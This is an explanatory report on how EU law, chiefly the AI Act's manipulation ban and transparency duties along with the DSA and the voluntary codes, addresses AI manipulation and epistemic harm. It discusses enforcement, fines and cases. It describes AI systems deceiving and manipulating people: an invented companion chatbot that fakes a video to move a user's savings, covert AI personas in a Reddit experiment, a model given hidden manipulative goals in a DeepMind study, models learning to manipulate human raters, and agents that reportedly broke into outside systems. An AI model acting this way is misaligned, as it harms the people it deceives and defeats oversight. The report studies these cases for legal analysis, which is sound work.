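# How EU law addresses AI manipulation and epistemic harm

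## The EU's four instruments and who enforces them

The European Union has no single law on manipulation by artificial intelligence (AI). Four instruments each cover part of the subject. Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), bans AI systems that manipulate people in seriously harmful ways. Article 50 of the act requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with AI, and to mark or label certain AI-generated content. The Digital Services Act, or DSA (Regulation (EU) 2022/2065), governs online platforms, search engines and other intermediaries, and requires the largest of them to assess and reduce the risks their services create for society. The Code of Practice on Disinformation (the disinformation code) is a set of voluntary commitments that became a code of conduct under the DSA in 2025.

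### One chatbot, four instruments

An invented case shows where each instrument applies. A company sells a companion chatbot by subscription. Over several weeks, the chatbot convinces a lonely user that his bank is about to collapse. It supports this claim with a fabricated video of the bank's director and steers him into moving his savings to an investment that pays the company a commission. He then posts the video on a large social network, where thousands of people watch it.

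Article 5 covers the system's design. To apply the ban, an authority would have to find manipulative or deceptive techniques, a distorted decision and significant harm (or a reasonable likelihood of it). A persuasive chatbot or an unwise purchase is not enough on its own.

Article 50 covers disclosure. The user must know that he is talking to a machine, and the video must carry a signal that lets software detect its origin. These duties do not cover the persuasion itself. If the company discloses everything and the user still hands over his savings, the company has complied with Article 50, and any case against it under the AI Act has to rest on Article 5.

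Once the video is on the social network, the DSA applies. A large enough network must assess how its service spreads deceptive content and take steps to address it, but that duty concerns the service as a whole rather than one man's savings. The network may also have signed the voluntary disinformation code, and the chatbot company may have signed the transparency code, a voluntary code of June 2026 on marking and labelling AI-generated content. The transparency code had more than 180 signatories by early August, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

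A company's duties under the AI Act depend on its role. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The chatbot company is a provider. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority in a professional capacity, as an investment firm would if it ran the same chatbot on its website. The lonely user is neither, because he acts privately, so the AI Act's labelling duty for deployers does not apply to him when he posts the video. That leaves the network's duties under the DSA. The heaviest of these apply only to very large services, which are platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and have been designated as very large by the Commission.

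The case also involves two kinds of harm. The user lost money through a decision he would not otherwise have made. The people who watched the video may have made no decision at all, but they now believe something false about a bank and perhaps trust genuine videos a little less. This second kind is epistemic harm, which is damage to people's ability to form well-founded beliefs and judge for themselves.

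Article 5 of the AI Act covers only manipulation. It requires a distorted decision, so it doesn't cover a false belief that nobody acts on. "Epistemic harm" is not a term of EU law, though some texts address related concerns. A recital of the AI Act (part of the preamble, which guides interpretation but creates no duties) gives trust in the information ecosystem as a reason for marking AI content. The DSA lists negative effects on civic discourse and elections among the risks that very large services must assess. EU law therefore protects beliefs through disclosure and platforms' risk management rather than through Article 5, the binding rule with the highest fines.

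### The timetable and the AI Omnibus

Article 5 has applied since 2 February 2025 and Article 50 since 2 August 2026. The chapter on penalties has applied since 2 August 2025, and general enforcement started a year later, as the timeline in the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) sets out. The manipulation ban was therefore law for eighteen months before the Commission announced that its enforcement had begun. Companies still had to obey it during that time, because an EU regulation binds them directly, without a national statute.

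The AI Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is a European Union law of 8 July 2026 that amended the AI Act shortly before most of it was due to apply. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, and moved the supervision of many AI systems from national authorities to the Commission.

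The new ban took effect on 2 December 2026. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists it last among nine prohibited practices. The first two are harmful manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerabilities, and the Omnibus did not change their wording. The Omnibus did give providers whose generative systems were already on the market before 2 August 2026 four more months, until 2 December, to add the machine-readable marking required by Article 50.

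### Who supervises which system

For Articles 5 and 50, the enforcer depends on who built the system and where it runs. The default is a national market surveillance authority, and each member state must appoint at least one. These authorities can monitor systems remotely, demand documentation, data sets and source code, order corrections and impose penalties, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. Anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement can complain to them.

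The AI Omnibus took two groups of systems out of their hands and made the AI Office, a part of the Commission, exclusively competent for them:

- AI systems built on a general-purpose AI model (a model that can perform many different tasks, like those behind the main chatbots), where the same company or corporate group developed both the model and the system;
- AI systems that constitute a very large service, or that a company has integrated into one.

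The first group has exceptions. National authorities remain responsible for AI systems related to products under EU safety legislation, systems for critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and certain systems that police, border agencies and financial institutions provide. Most of these exceptions have little to do with manipulation, but the product exception might, because EU product safety legislation covers toys. A talking toy would therefore remain under a national authority even if its maker had also trained the model inside it.

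The AI Office supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same group. Suppose a retailer puts a ready-made chatbot on its website, and the chatbot runs on its developer's own model. The AI Office then supervises the developer, and a national authority supervises the retailer. In the invented case, a national authority supervises the companion company if it rents a model from another company, as a small firm probably would. If it trained its own general-purpose model, the AI Office supervises it. The Office now also supervises AI features inside services such as Instagram, YouTube and Google Search, according to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026).

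A national authority that suspects a company supervised by the AI Office can send the Office a reasoned request, and the Office has four months to say whether it will act. The Office can demand information, enter business premises, copy and seal records, order a company to give access to an AI system and explain it, and make a company's promises binding. Rijo reported that on 12 October 2026 the Commission opened a consultation on draft procedural rules about access to the case file and time limits for fines, and that it planned to adopt them before the end of the year.

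Under the DSA, the Commission supervises the systemic risk duties of very large services, and national regulators called Digital Services Coordinators oversee smaller ones. The Commission therefore supervises an AI system inside a very large service under both the DSA and the AI Act. A recital of the AI Omnibus makes the DSA's risk assessments, mitigation measures and audits the "first point of entry" for examining such a system, but the AI Office may still investigate a breach of the AI Act afterwards. Although the reform is meant to make supervision coherent, the same recital lets the authorities use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. On its face, this means the AI Office would need a platform's consent to use the platform's own risk report against it, even if the report described a manipulative AI feature in detail.

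The disinformation code has no enforcer of its own, and its weight comes from the DSA's audits of very large services that sign it.

Separately from the four instruments, providers of the most advanced general-purpose models must address large-scale risks, which the European Commission says include harmful manipulation. These duties apply to the model, not to any particular chatbot, and only the AI Office enforces them. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

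### The fines

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Applies from | Enforcer | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | Providers and deployers | 2 February 2025 | National authority or AI Office | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Providers and deployers | 2 August 2026 | National authority or AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover |
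| DSA, systemic risk duties | Very large services | August 2023 for the first services designated | Commission | 6% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Disinformation code | Signatories | July 2025 as a code of conduct | None of its own | None |

Under the AI Act, a large company's maximum fine is the higher of the two figures. In both rows, the percentage gives the higher figure once turnover exceeds €500 million. A company with a turnover of €10 billion risks a fine of up to €700 million for a manipulative system and up to €300 million for a failure to disclose.

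For small and medium-sized enterprises, the ceiling is instead the lower of the two figures. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million, a plausible size for the maker of a companion app, risks a fine of at most €140,000 under Article 5 and €60,000 under Article 50. The AI Omnibus extended the lower ceiling to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the small-business category, but only for the lesser infringements. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million therefore faces a ceiling of €3 million under Article 50 but €35 million under Article 5.

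The AI Office can also impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day that a company refuses an inspection, withholds information or ignores a decision. If a company has already paid a fine under another law for the same conduct, the authorities are to take that fine into account, so the 7% and 6% are not simply added together.

### How ready the authorities are

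Member states had until 2 August 2025 to appoint their authorities. *Who Oversees AI in the EU* (2025) found that most were behind schedule one week before the deadline. By March 2026, the Commission's list of national contact points covered eight of the 27 member states, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament. For three of the eight (Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain), a note on the list said the national decision was still awaiting final adoption.

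The latest full count is somewhat better, but it covers the authorities that states have designated, not the contact points on the Commission's list. It comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the AI Act. On 17 June 2026 the institute found that nine states had designated both of the authorities the act requires: a market surveillance authority, and a notifying authority, which approves the bodies that certify high-risk systems. Another twelve were partway there, with a bill, an announcement or one of the two authorities. Six had designated nobody: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece. The difference between the Commission's eight and the institute's nine doesn't show a trend, because a state can meet one measure without meeting the other. Finland's law had been in force since January, yet the Commission's list was blank for Finland in the spring,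 while Latvia was on the list without having completed its designations.

Germany's Federal Network Agency became responsible for market surveillance and complaints later, on 29 July 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring*. Sources disagree about Denmark. The Future of Life Institute counts it among the nine because of a law in force since August 2025, but B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), a Danish newspaper report of 6 August, found that the country had not yet appointed a supervisor and had no route for complaints. The two sources may be referring to different duties, since the Danish law took effect a year before Article 50 began to apply.

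A formal appointment also does not show that a body can handle a manipulation case. Communications regulators have the leading role in Cyprus, Finland, Lithuania and Slovenia, and a cybersecurity agency has it in Italy. Hungary appointed its Minister for Enterprise Development, which is hard to reconcile with the AI Act's requirement that these authorities act independently. Marcelin reports researchers' warning that such a decentralised system could lead to uneven enforcement. For manipulation, that unevenness would depend largely on whose model a product uses. The best-known chatbots mostly run on their developers' own models, so they fall to the AI Office. Smaller companion apps that run on other companies' models fall to the national authorities, some of which did not exist in June. The AI Office's online complaint tool does not cover these apps, because it takes complaints only about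 providers that the Office supervises.

The AI Office's model evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Omnibus provides for "adequate resources" for the Office, but subject to the normal budget procedure, so that commitment creates no posts. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. Some experts want a new European digital agency to take over the work, according to Euronews' *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* (2026).

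The Office's first reported enforcement steps were requests for information about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used, not about manipulation. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner in charge of technology, announced them in October 2026. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that the recipients reportedly included OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems over the summer. Further questions in November covered how many such incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. Work on manipulation was at an earlier stage. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that member states compared their experience with the prohibited practices at a meeting on 18 November, and that the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which brings together industry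 and civil society, was considering AI companions as a possible topic for its advice.

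## What must be proved under the ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act applies to companies that put an AI system on the market, put it into service or use it. To apply the ban, an authority has to show four things:

- The system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
- The technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour. It appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, and so leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
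- The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.
- A plausible causal link connects the technique, the behaviour and the harm.

As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have decided a case under this ban or under Article 5(1)(b), the related ban on exploiting vulnerabilities. Some websites report fines for manipulation, but they name neither the company nor the authority, so nobody can check the claims. In May, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), its first review of the prohibitions, noted a lack of practical experience with them.

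There are no decisions yet, so the main guide to the four conditions is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The Commission published them in February 2025, and BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) dates their formal enactment to July. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. The Commission wants authorities to read the prohibitions narrowly, partly because they carry the act's highest fines.

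### Which techniques count

The AI Act does not define any of the three kinds of technique. The European Commission describes subliminal techniques as influences that people do not consciously notice, such as images shown too briefly to register or words hidden under other sounds. Purposefully manipulative techniques are designed, or objectively aim, to steer behaviour in a way that undermines free choice, such as when a system uses someone's personal data to write highly persuasive messages. A technique can qualify even if the person notices it, as long as they cannot resist it. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information, as when a chatbot imitates a relative's voice to run a scam. A visible AI label lowers the risk of deception but does not rule out a breach of the ban.

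According to the Commission, the ban on "purposefully" manipulative techniques can apply even if nobody at the company intended the manipulation. It can apply when a system picks up these techniques from training data that contain many examples of them. It can also apply when a system learns them from human feedback, because manipulating the people who rate its answers earns it better ratings.

The ban does not cover incidental manipulation if the provider has taken appropriate preventive measures. Ordinary hallucinations (false statements that a model produces by accident) may also fall outside the ban, particularly if the provider has warned users, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health and elections. In practice this looks more like a negligence standard than strict liability, because it depends on which harms the provider could have foreseen and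 what it did about them.

Some descriptions of the ban are therefore wrong, or at least out of date. The Commission's original proposal covered only subliminal techniques and required an intention to modify behaviour. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, recounts how amendments from the European Parliament widened the ban on both points. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) still describes Article 5 as a ban on "subliminal techniques" and the exploitation of vulnerabilities. That leaves out manipulative and deceptive techniques, the ones a chatbot is most likely to use.

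### From a distorted decision to significant harm

According to the European Commission, an authority can show that a technique is likely to impair the decisions of an average member of the group the system targets. The impairment must be substantial, but the authority does not have to show that the technique actually misled a particular user. The evidence can include scientific findings and information about the system's real-life effects on people.

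The harm must be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Whether it is significant depends on how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, how long it lasts and whether it is reversible. Bruises usually do not qualify as significant harm, but encouragement to self-harm does. A companion app may qualify if it makes its users emotionally dependent, but not if it merely keeps them engaged through human-like warmth. The difference is one of degree, and an authority might need months of user data to establish it.

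Requiring a causal link protects companies from blame for events outside their control. If a user becomes depressed because of something in their private life that the provider could not have known about, the ban does not apply. The Commission adds that a system's opacity may affect the conclusion about causation, but does not say in whose favour.

Lawful persuasion falls outside the ban. The Commission distinguishes it from manipulation mainly by openness. Persuasion gives people accurate information and lets them weigh it, while manipulation usually works covertly. The same technology can be used for either. A company that analyses customers' emotions with their knowledge to give better support is persuading them, but it is manipulating them if it secretly infers their emotions to find the moment when they will accept a higher price. Even subliminal methods can be acceptable if people freely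 agree to them, for example to learn a language faster.

### How the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities differs

Article 5(1)(b) applies when a system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and materially distorts behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The system does not have to use any particular technique. The authority also does not have to show that the person was less able to make an informed decision, because the European Commission assumes that these vulnerabilities already reduce that ability. One of the Commission's examples is an AI toy that offers children digital rewards for climbing furniture or handling sharp objects.

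The list of vulnerabilities is closed. Extreme poverty counts as a specific social or economic situation, and over-indebtedness, temporary unemployment and migration status may count. Loneliness does not count, because anyone can experience it. In the invented case, the lonely man who moved his savings on a companion chatbot's advice would therefore have to rely on Article 5(1)(a), where his loneliness would still matter as a weakness that the manipulation exploited.

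If both bans seem to apply, the authority uses the one that fits the dominant feature of the case. For example, targeting older people because of reduced cognitive capacity falls under Article 5(1)(b), while flashing hidden images at everyone falls under Article 5(1)(a).

### Two cases

One of the European Commission's examples is a chatbot built to help people live healthily. It instead exploits some users' vulnerabilities and leads them into dangerous habits, such as excessive exercise without rest or water. The provider could reasonably expect certain users to follow advice they would not otherwise have followed, and to suffer a heart attack or another serious health problem. The ban applies if the provider has not taken appropriate preventive measures, whatever the provider intended. It applies even if no one has been harmed yet, because a reasonable likelihood of such harm is enough.

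The example is easy because it assumes the fact that is hardest to prove, that the chatbot exploited a vulnerability. If it had only given bad advice, the case would be closer to an ordinary hallucination, though the transcript might look much the same.

A real experiment on Reddit is harder to fit under the ban. In late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly tested AI persuasion on r/changemyview, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. AI-run accounts joined the debates under invented identities, including a trauma counsellor and a survivor of sexual assault. Some tailored their replies to what a model had inferred about the other person from their earlier posts.

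An authority could easily show that a deceptive technique was used. It is less clear that it could show material distortion. Some users said they had changed their minds, but they may have been persuaded by good arguments rather than by the false identities.

The case would probably fail because significant harm would be hard to prove. Changing one's view on a debating forum rarely damages health or finances. Users might well feel distressed on learning about the experiment, but Article 5 requires harm that results from the distorted behaviour, not from discovering the experiment. Significant harm would be much easier to show if the same accounts had talked people out of taking prescribed medicine. Part of the experiment also took place before the ban applied, and the AI Act exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It is debatable whether that exemption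 covers experiments on unwitting members of the public.

### Is the ban too vague?

Critics object that "subliminal" and "manipulative" have no workable definitions. The Future of Privacy Forum finds that the ban's conditions include "some highly subjective elements" and expects the idea of influence on people's values and opinions to cause difficulties. The European Commission's list of subliminal techniques supports the objection. Besides flashed images and masked sounds, it includes drawing attention to some content so that people miss other content, and altering users' perception of time so that they become impatient. Ordinary web design constantly directs attention this way, and neither technique depends on a stimulus too faint or brief to perceive.

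Another objection is that it is nearly impossible to prove that a conversation with a chatbot caused a decision. People come with their own plans and talk to friends between sessions. After fifty messages, it may be impossible to say which message led to the decision, or whether the user would have made it anyway.

The Commission names a consumer law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, as a source of inspiration for reading Article 5. The directive bans misleading and aggressive selling, and it does not require proof that a practice changed anyone's behaviour. Authorities ask whether the practice is likely to lead an average consumer, who is reasonably well informed and observant, to make a purchase or similar decision they would not otherwise have made. They answer this by judgement rather than by a statistical test. In the *Compass Banca* case of 2024, the Court of Justice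 accepted that cognitive biases may impair an average consumer's decisions.

The average-person test works well where a system treats everyone alike, for example by showing every shopper the same false countdown. It is harder to apply to personalised persuasion because there is no single message whose effect on the average person can be assessed. A system may frighten one user and flatter another, and a message that exploits one person's fear of illness may have no effect on most readers. The Commission recognises the problem and lets authorities examine the effect on specific individuals instead. But this brings back much of the difficulty of proving what happened in one individual's mind, which the average-person test let authorities avoid.

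An authority might avoid this by treating the personalisation itself as the technique. It would ask whether a system that searches for each user's weak points is likely to distort decisions across the group it targets. No court has tested that reading. Consumer law has no threshold of significant harm, so it also can't be used as a guide for the final step.

### Testing models for manipulation

Experiments could supply some of the missing evidence, and developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a reason to run them. These developers must address systemic (large-scale) risks, and they can show that they do by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. The code lists harmful manipulation as one of these risks, alongside loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

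In March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a method for testing models for harmful manipulation. They applied it to the company's own Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies on topics in public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India.

Participants first rated a belief on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then discussed the topic with the model for at least five exchanges, while a control group read information cards. Like the model, the cards favoured one side rather than giving balanced information. Afterwards, participants gave their final view and chose whether to act on it, first by committing in principle and then by committing money.

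The researchers gave the model a hidden goal in both versions of the chat. In one, they also told it to use specific manipulative cues. In the other, they left out that instruction and told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.

The model behaved manipulatively when prompted to, and it could change both beliefs and behaviour. Results differed between topics and countries, and none of the studies took place in the EU, so the findings may not hold there. How often the model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict its success. For the purposes of Article 5, an authority that only counts manipulative phrases in chat logs has therefore not shown that they distorted anyone's decisions.

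A comparison with a control group can show an average effect without explaining why any one person changed their mind, which partly answers the objection about causation. However, the study's measure of success does not separate manipulation from honest persuasion. Researchers also cannot ethically cause significant harm to prove that a system causes it, so an authority would have to establish the harm from other evidence, such as complaints or medical records.

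### Autonomy and false beliefs

The European Commission says both manipulation bans are meant to protect individual autonomy and well-being, and it mentions the formation of opinions and beliefs several times. But the conditions protect autonomy only in part, because Article 5 requires a harmful outcome as well as manipulation. In one of the Commission's examples, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to make people quit smoking. The Commission places this chatbot outside the ban because the health benefits outweigh the temporary discomfort. Someone who objects to hidden influence on principle would still object to it. Their objection concerns what Akbulut and colleagues would call "process harm", which arises whenever manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning, whatever happens next.

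Election manipulation is the clearest example of distorted behaviour that may not cause significant harm. A vote is a decision, so a system that tricks people into voting differently could materially distort their behaviour, but a misled voter does not usually lose money or fall ill. The Commission accepts that wider harm to society can add to individual harm, but says the effects on individuals must be material and significant in each case. The Future of Privacy Forum similarly says that automated profiling for political targeting could have a "significant effect" on citizens under data protection law without causing significant harm under the AI Act.

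Some respondents to a 2025 consultation suggested banning AI-generated personas used for political messaging. The European Commission included this among the suggestions that did not appear to meet the threshold for prohibition. However, it thinks some systems behind political disinformation may fall under the manipulation bans if they meet every condition.

The code for general-purpose models goes further on this point, describing harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs among large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. A false belief can therefore matter even if nobody acts on it. But the code commits companies to assessing and reducing a risk and does not ban any system.

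### A ban defined by output

In its May 2026 review, the European Commission concluded that neither manipulation ban covered AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes, because such systems do not manipulate victims into harmful behaviour. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the Commission's guidelines, which list generating child sexual abuse material as an example of harm under Article 5(1)(b).

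The European Union closed the gap through the AI Omnibus, which bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. Because the new bans define a prohibited system by its output, an authority can test the system and look at what it produces, without having to show a distorted decision or significant harm.

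Providers breach the new bans if producing such material is the system's intended purpose, or if it is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Deployers breach them only if they use a system in order to create the material.

On the day the bans took effect, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was already questioning Google, Apple and Meta about how "nudification" apps reach users through their platforms.

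## The duties to disclose and label AI-generated content

To enforce Article 50 of the AI Act, an authority only has to show that a company left out a required notice, mark or label. It doesn't have to prove that the system distorted anyone's decision or did any harm. Providers must tell people when they are talking to an AI, and must mark what their systems generate. Deployers must tell people about emotion recognition, and must label deepfakes and certain published text. The European Commission published the main guide to these duties, *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), on 20 July, thirteen days before they began to apply. Like the guidelines on Article 5, these guidelines are not binding.

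### Telling people they are talking to an AI

This duty covers systems that hold a two-way exchange with people, such as chatbots, voice assistants, companion apps and AI-run accounts on social networks. The provider must design the system so that users learn they are dealing with an AI by the start of the exchange. An AI agent that writes emails or negotiates contracts must identify itself as an AI to the people it contacts, and the Commission adds that it must disclose whom it is acting for. Recommender systems need no notice because they do not converse with people.

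A single prominent notice is usually enough, but the Commission expects periodic reminders in riskier settings, including financial and health advice, services that children or elderly people use, and companion apps whose users may become emotionally dependent. Providers cannot hide the notice in their terms and conditions or rely on a vague word such as "assistant". The system must also disclose that it is an AI whenever a user asks.

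No notice is needed if a reasonably well-informed and observant person would find it obvious that they are dealing with an AI. The Commission reads this exception narrowly. A coding assistant sold only to professional developers can rely on it, but a chatbot open to the general public cannot, because its users include children and people who know little about AI. The law also exempts systems authorised for detecting or investigating crime, such as an undercover AI agent, but not a police chatbot that takes reports from the public.

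The University of Zurich's covert Reddit accounts would be a borderline case here too, because of the exemption for scientific research. The Commission's examples of exempt research include an experiment on whether people can tell a talking AI from a human, which would be invalid if a notice told participants which one they were hearing.

### Machine-readable marking

Providers of systems that generate or alter images, audio, video or text must mark the output in a form that software can read. They must also provide a tool that detects the mark. The technique must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, and providers may take its cost into account.

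Standard editing and changes that leave the substance intact, such as correcting grammar, translating a text or removing red-eye from a photo, need no mark. Summarising a text, inserting a person into a photo and cloning a voice are not exempt. The Commission also exempts source code, very short outputs and some technical material that stays inside a company. The exception for fighting crime applies here too.

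The AI Omnibus gives providers of generative systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. This grace period applies only to the marking duty, so existing chatbots still had to tell users from 2 August that they were AI. Systems launched on or after 2 August had to mark their output from the first day. Nobody has to mark content generated before 2 August.

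### Notice of emotion recognition

Deployers must inform people exposed to a system that uses biometric data, such as a face or a voice, to infer their emotions or intentions or to sort them into categories, such as age groups. A sign at the entrance to an exhibition room can be enough. Article 50 does not require deployers to explain why they use the system, although data protection law may. Uses that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crime are exempt.

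This duty covers only systems that use biometric data, which is an important limit where manipulation is concerned. A chatbot that infers from a man's typed messages that he is lonely is not using biometric data, so the duty does not entitle him to know about the inference.

### Labels on deepfakes and published text

A deployer that makes a deepfake must disclose this with a label that people can see or hear without any special tool, so the provider's hidden mark is not enough. The AI Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered image, audio or video that resembles "existing" persons, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The Commission interprets "existing" to cover anything that could plausibly exist, so a realistic video of an invented person can qualify, though a court could read the word more literally. Content can be a deepfake even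 if the deployer did not intend to deceive anyone. A picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not a deepfake, but an advertisement that makes a product look better than it really is may be one.

A deployer must disclose a deepfake even if it belongs to an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work. An altered photo that plainly mocks a politician's policy qualifies for this lighter duty, while deadpan satire that viewers could mistake for news does not. The Commission wants the ordinary label on works that both inform and entertain.

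Deployers must also label AI-generated or AI-altered text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as politics, public health or consumer safety. The text needs no label if it has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. The review has to include fact-checking, so a spell-check or a review by another AI system is not enough. The exemption lapses if an AI tool makes substantive changes after the editor has approved the text. It covers only text, so a newspaper that makes a deepfake video has to label it even if the editor-in-chief has checked every frame. The exception for fighting crime applies to both this label and the deepfake label.

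A chatbot's answer to one person is not "published", because publication requires a fairly large and open-ended readership. The Commission's example is a news summary that only the user who asked for it can see. If that summary is slanted towards one party, Article 50 requires no label beyond the notice that the user is talking to an AI, though the provider must still add a hidden mark to longer text. A newspaper that put the same summary on its website without review would have to label it. A chatbot could therefore give slanted answers to millions of people, one at a time, without anyone having to label them. In experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, conversations of this kind changed participants' beliefs, which suggests that the lack of a label matters.

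### One video from generator to viewer

Suppose a political party uses a commercial AI video generator to show a rival giving a speech he never gave. The company behind the generator is the provider, so it must build in the hidden mark. If it follows the transparency code, the video is marked with both metadata (information attached to the file) and a watermark embedded in the pictures and sound.

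As the deployer, the party must add the visible label. If it commissioned the video from an agency and let the agency decide whether and how to use AI, the agency must add the label instead. A party that omits the label may also be using a deceptive technique under Article 5, though an authority would still have to prove the other conditions of that article's ban.

The party then uploads the video to a social network. A platform that only distributes other people's content is not a deployer, so the AI Act does not oblige it to preserve the marks or the label. The Commission "strongly" encourages it to do so, and very large services have a separate duty under the DSA. In October 2025, before Article 50 applied, *The Washington Post* uploaded a fake video made with OpenAI's Sora to eight platforms. Only YouTube told users that the video was not real, and it did so in the video's description.

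Next, a viewer records the screen, crops out the label and posts the clip again. The new file lacks the original metadata. The viewer has only passed the content on, so the AI Act does not require him to restore the label. As a private user, he would not have had to label the deepfake even if he had made it himself.

By now the watermark may be the only disclosure left. The next viewer cannot see it and will learn of it only by becoming suspicious and checking the clip with the right detector. A negative result would not prove that the clip is genuine, because editing may have destroyed the watermark or the generator may never have added one.

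### What the transparency code adds

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out one group of commitments for providers and another for deployers. Six independent experts led the drafting, and the Commission published the code on 10 June 2026.

Providers generally commit to marking content with both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Plain text, such as a chat reply, cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and text shorter than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words) needs no marking. Providers must offer a free detector, although those with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who use it very heavily. Watermark detection is less reliable in plain text, so providers may restrict it to verified experts, such as journalists and researchers. Ordinary readers may therefore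 be able to check a suspicious video but not a suspicious article.

The marks should survive compression, cropping, screen recording, printing and scanning. But Bontcheva and colleagues set no maximum error rate, and providers test their marks against internal benchmarks until recognised ones exist. Providers have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together, for example through a shared service or a public signal in the content that shows which detector to use. Until then, someone checking a suspicious video may have to try one company's detector after another.

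For deployers, the code mostly covers how the label looks. The label's main element is the capital letters "AI", and the EU provides a free icon. People must be able to notice the label without clicking. An audio deepfake should normally begin with a short spoken disclaimer, and where appropriate deployers must also state whether AI generated the recording or only modified it. The code encourages deployers to include this detail in visual labels but does not require it.

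Companies that do not sign the code have the same legal duties as those that do. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have assessed the code as adequate. Authorities will therefore concentrate on whether signatories keep their commitments, and may reduce fines for those that do. A company that has not signed must demonstrate compliance in another way, such as by comparing its measures with the code's, and can expect more requests for information. The Commission calls signing a "legally certain" way to demonstrate compliance, but under the code, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A signatory whose watermark fails in practice could therefore still face enforcement.

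By 18 November 2026, the European Commission's list had 266 signatories, of which 103 had signed the providers' section and 219 the deployers' section. The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and the image-generation company Black Forest Labs. The list does not include xAI, Amazon, Apple, Adobe, Midjourney, Stability AI, ElevenLabs or TikTok. Meta changed course by signing, as Euronews (2025) reported that it had refused to sign the code for general-purpose models. In *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, Reinisch (2026) presented the decision as continuing the labelling policy that Meta announced in February 2024.

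A company that has not signed the code may still mark AI-generated content. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, named Apple and ElevenLabs as partners in Google's work on AI transparency, which includes the SynthID watermark. A different concern is that the deployers' list includes no major political party, though it does include Lufthansa, the National Bank of Romania, many small agencies and several Lithuanian and Greek news sites.

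### Do generators mark their output?

Before the disclosure and labelling duties applied, most widely used image generators did not meet them. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) examined 50 of these systems and found that 19 (38%) had adequate watermarking and four (8%) adequately labelled deepfakes.

These figures date from March 2025, so they are a baseline rather than a test of the law. They also count systems rather than images. If the most popular generators were more likely to add watermarks, more than 38% of AI images would have had one.

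### Do labels change what people believe?

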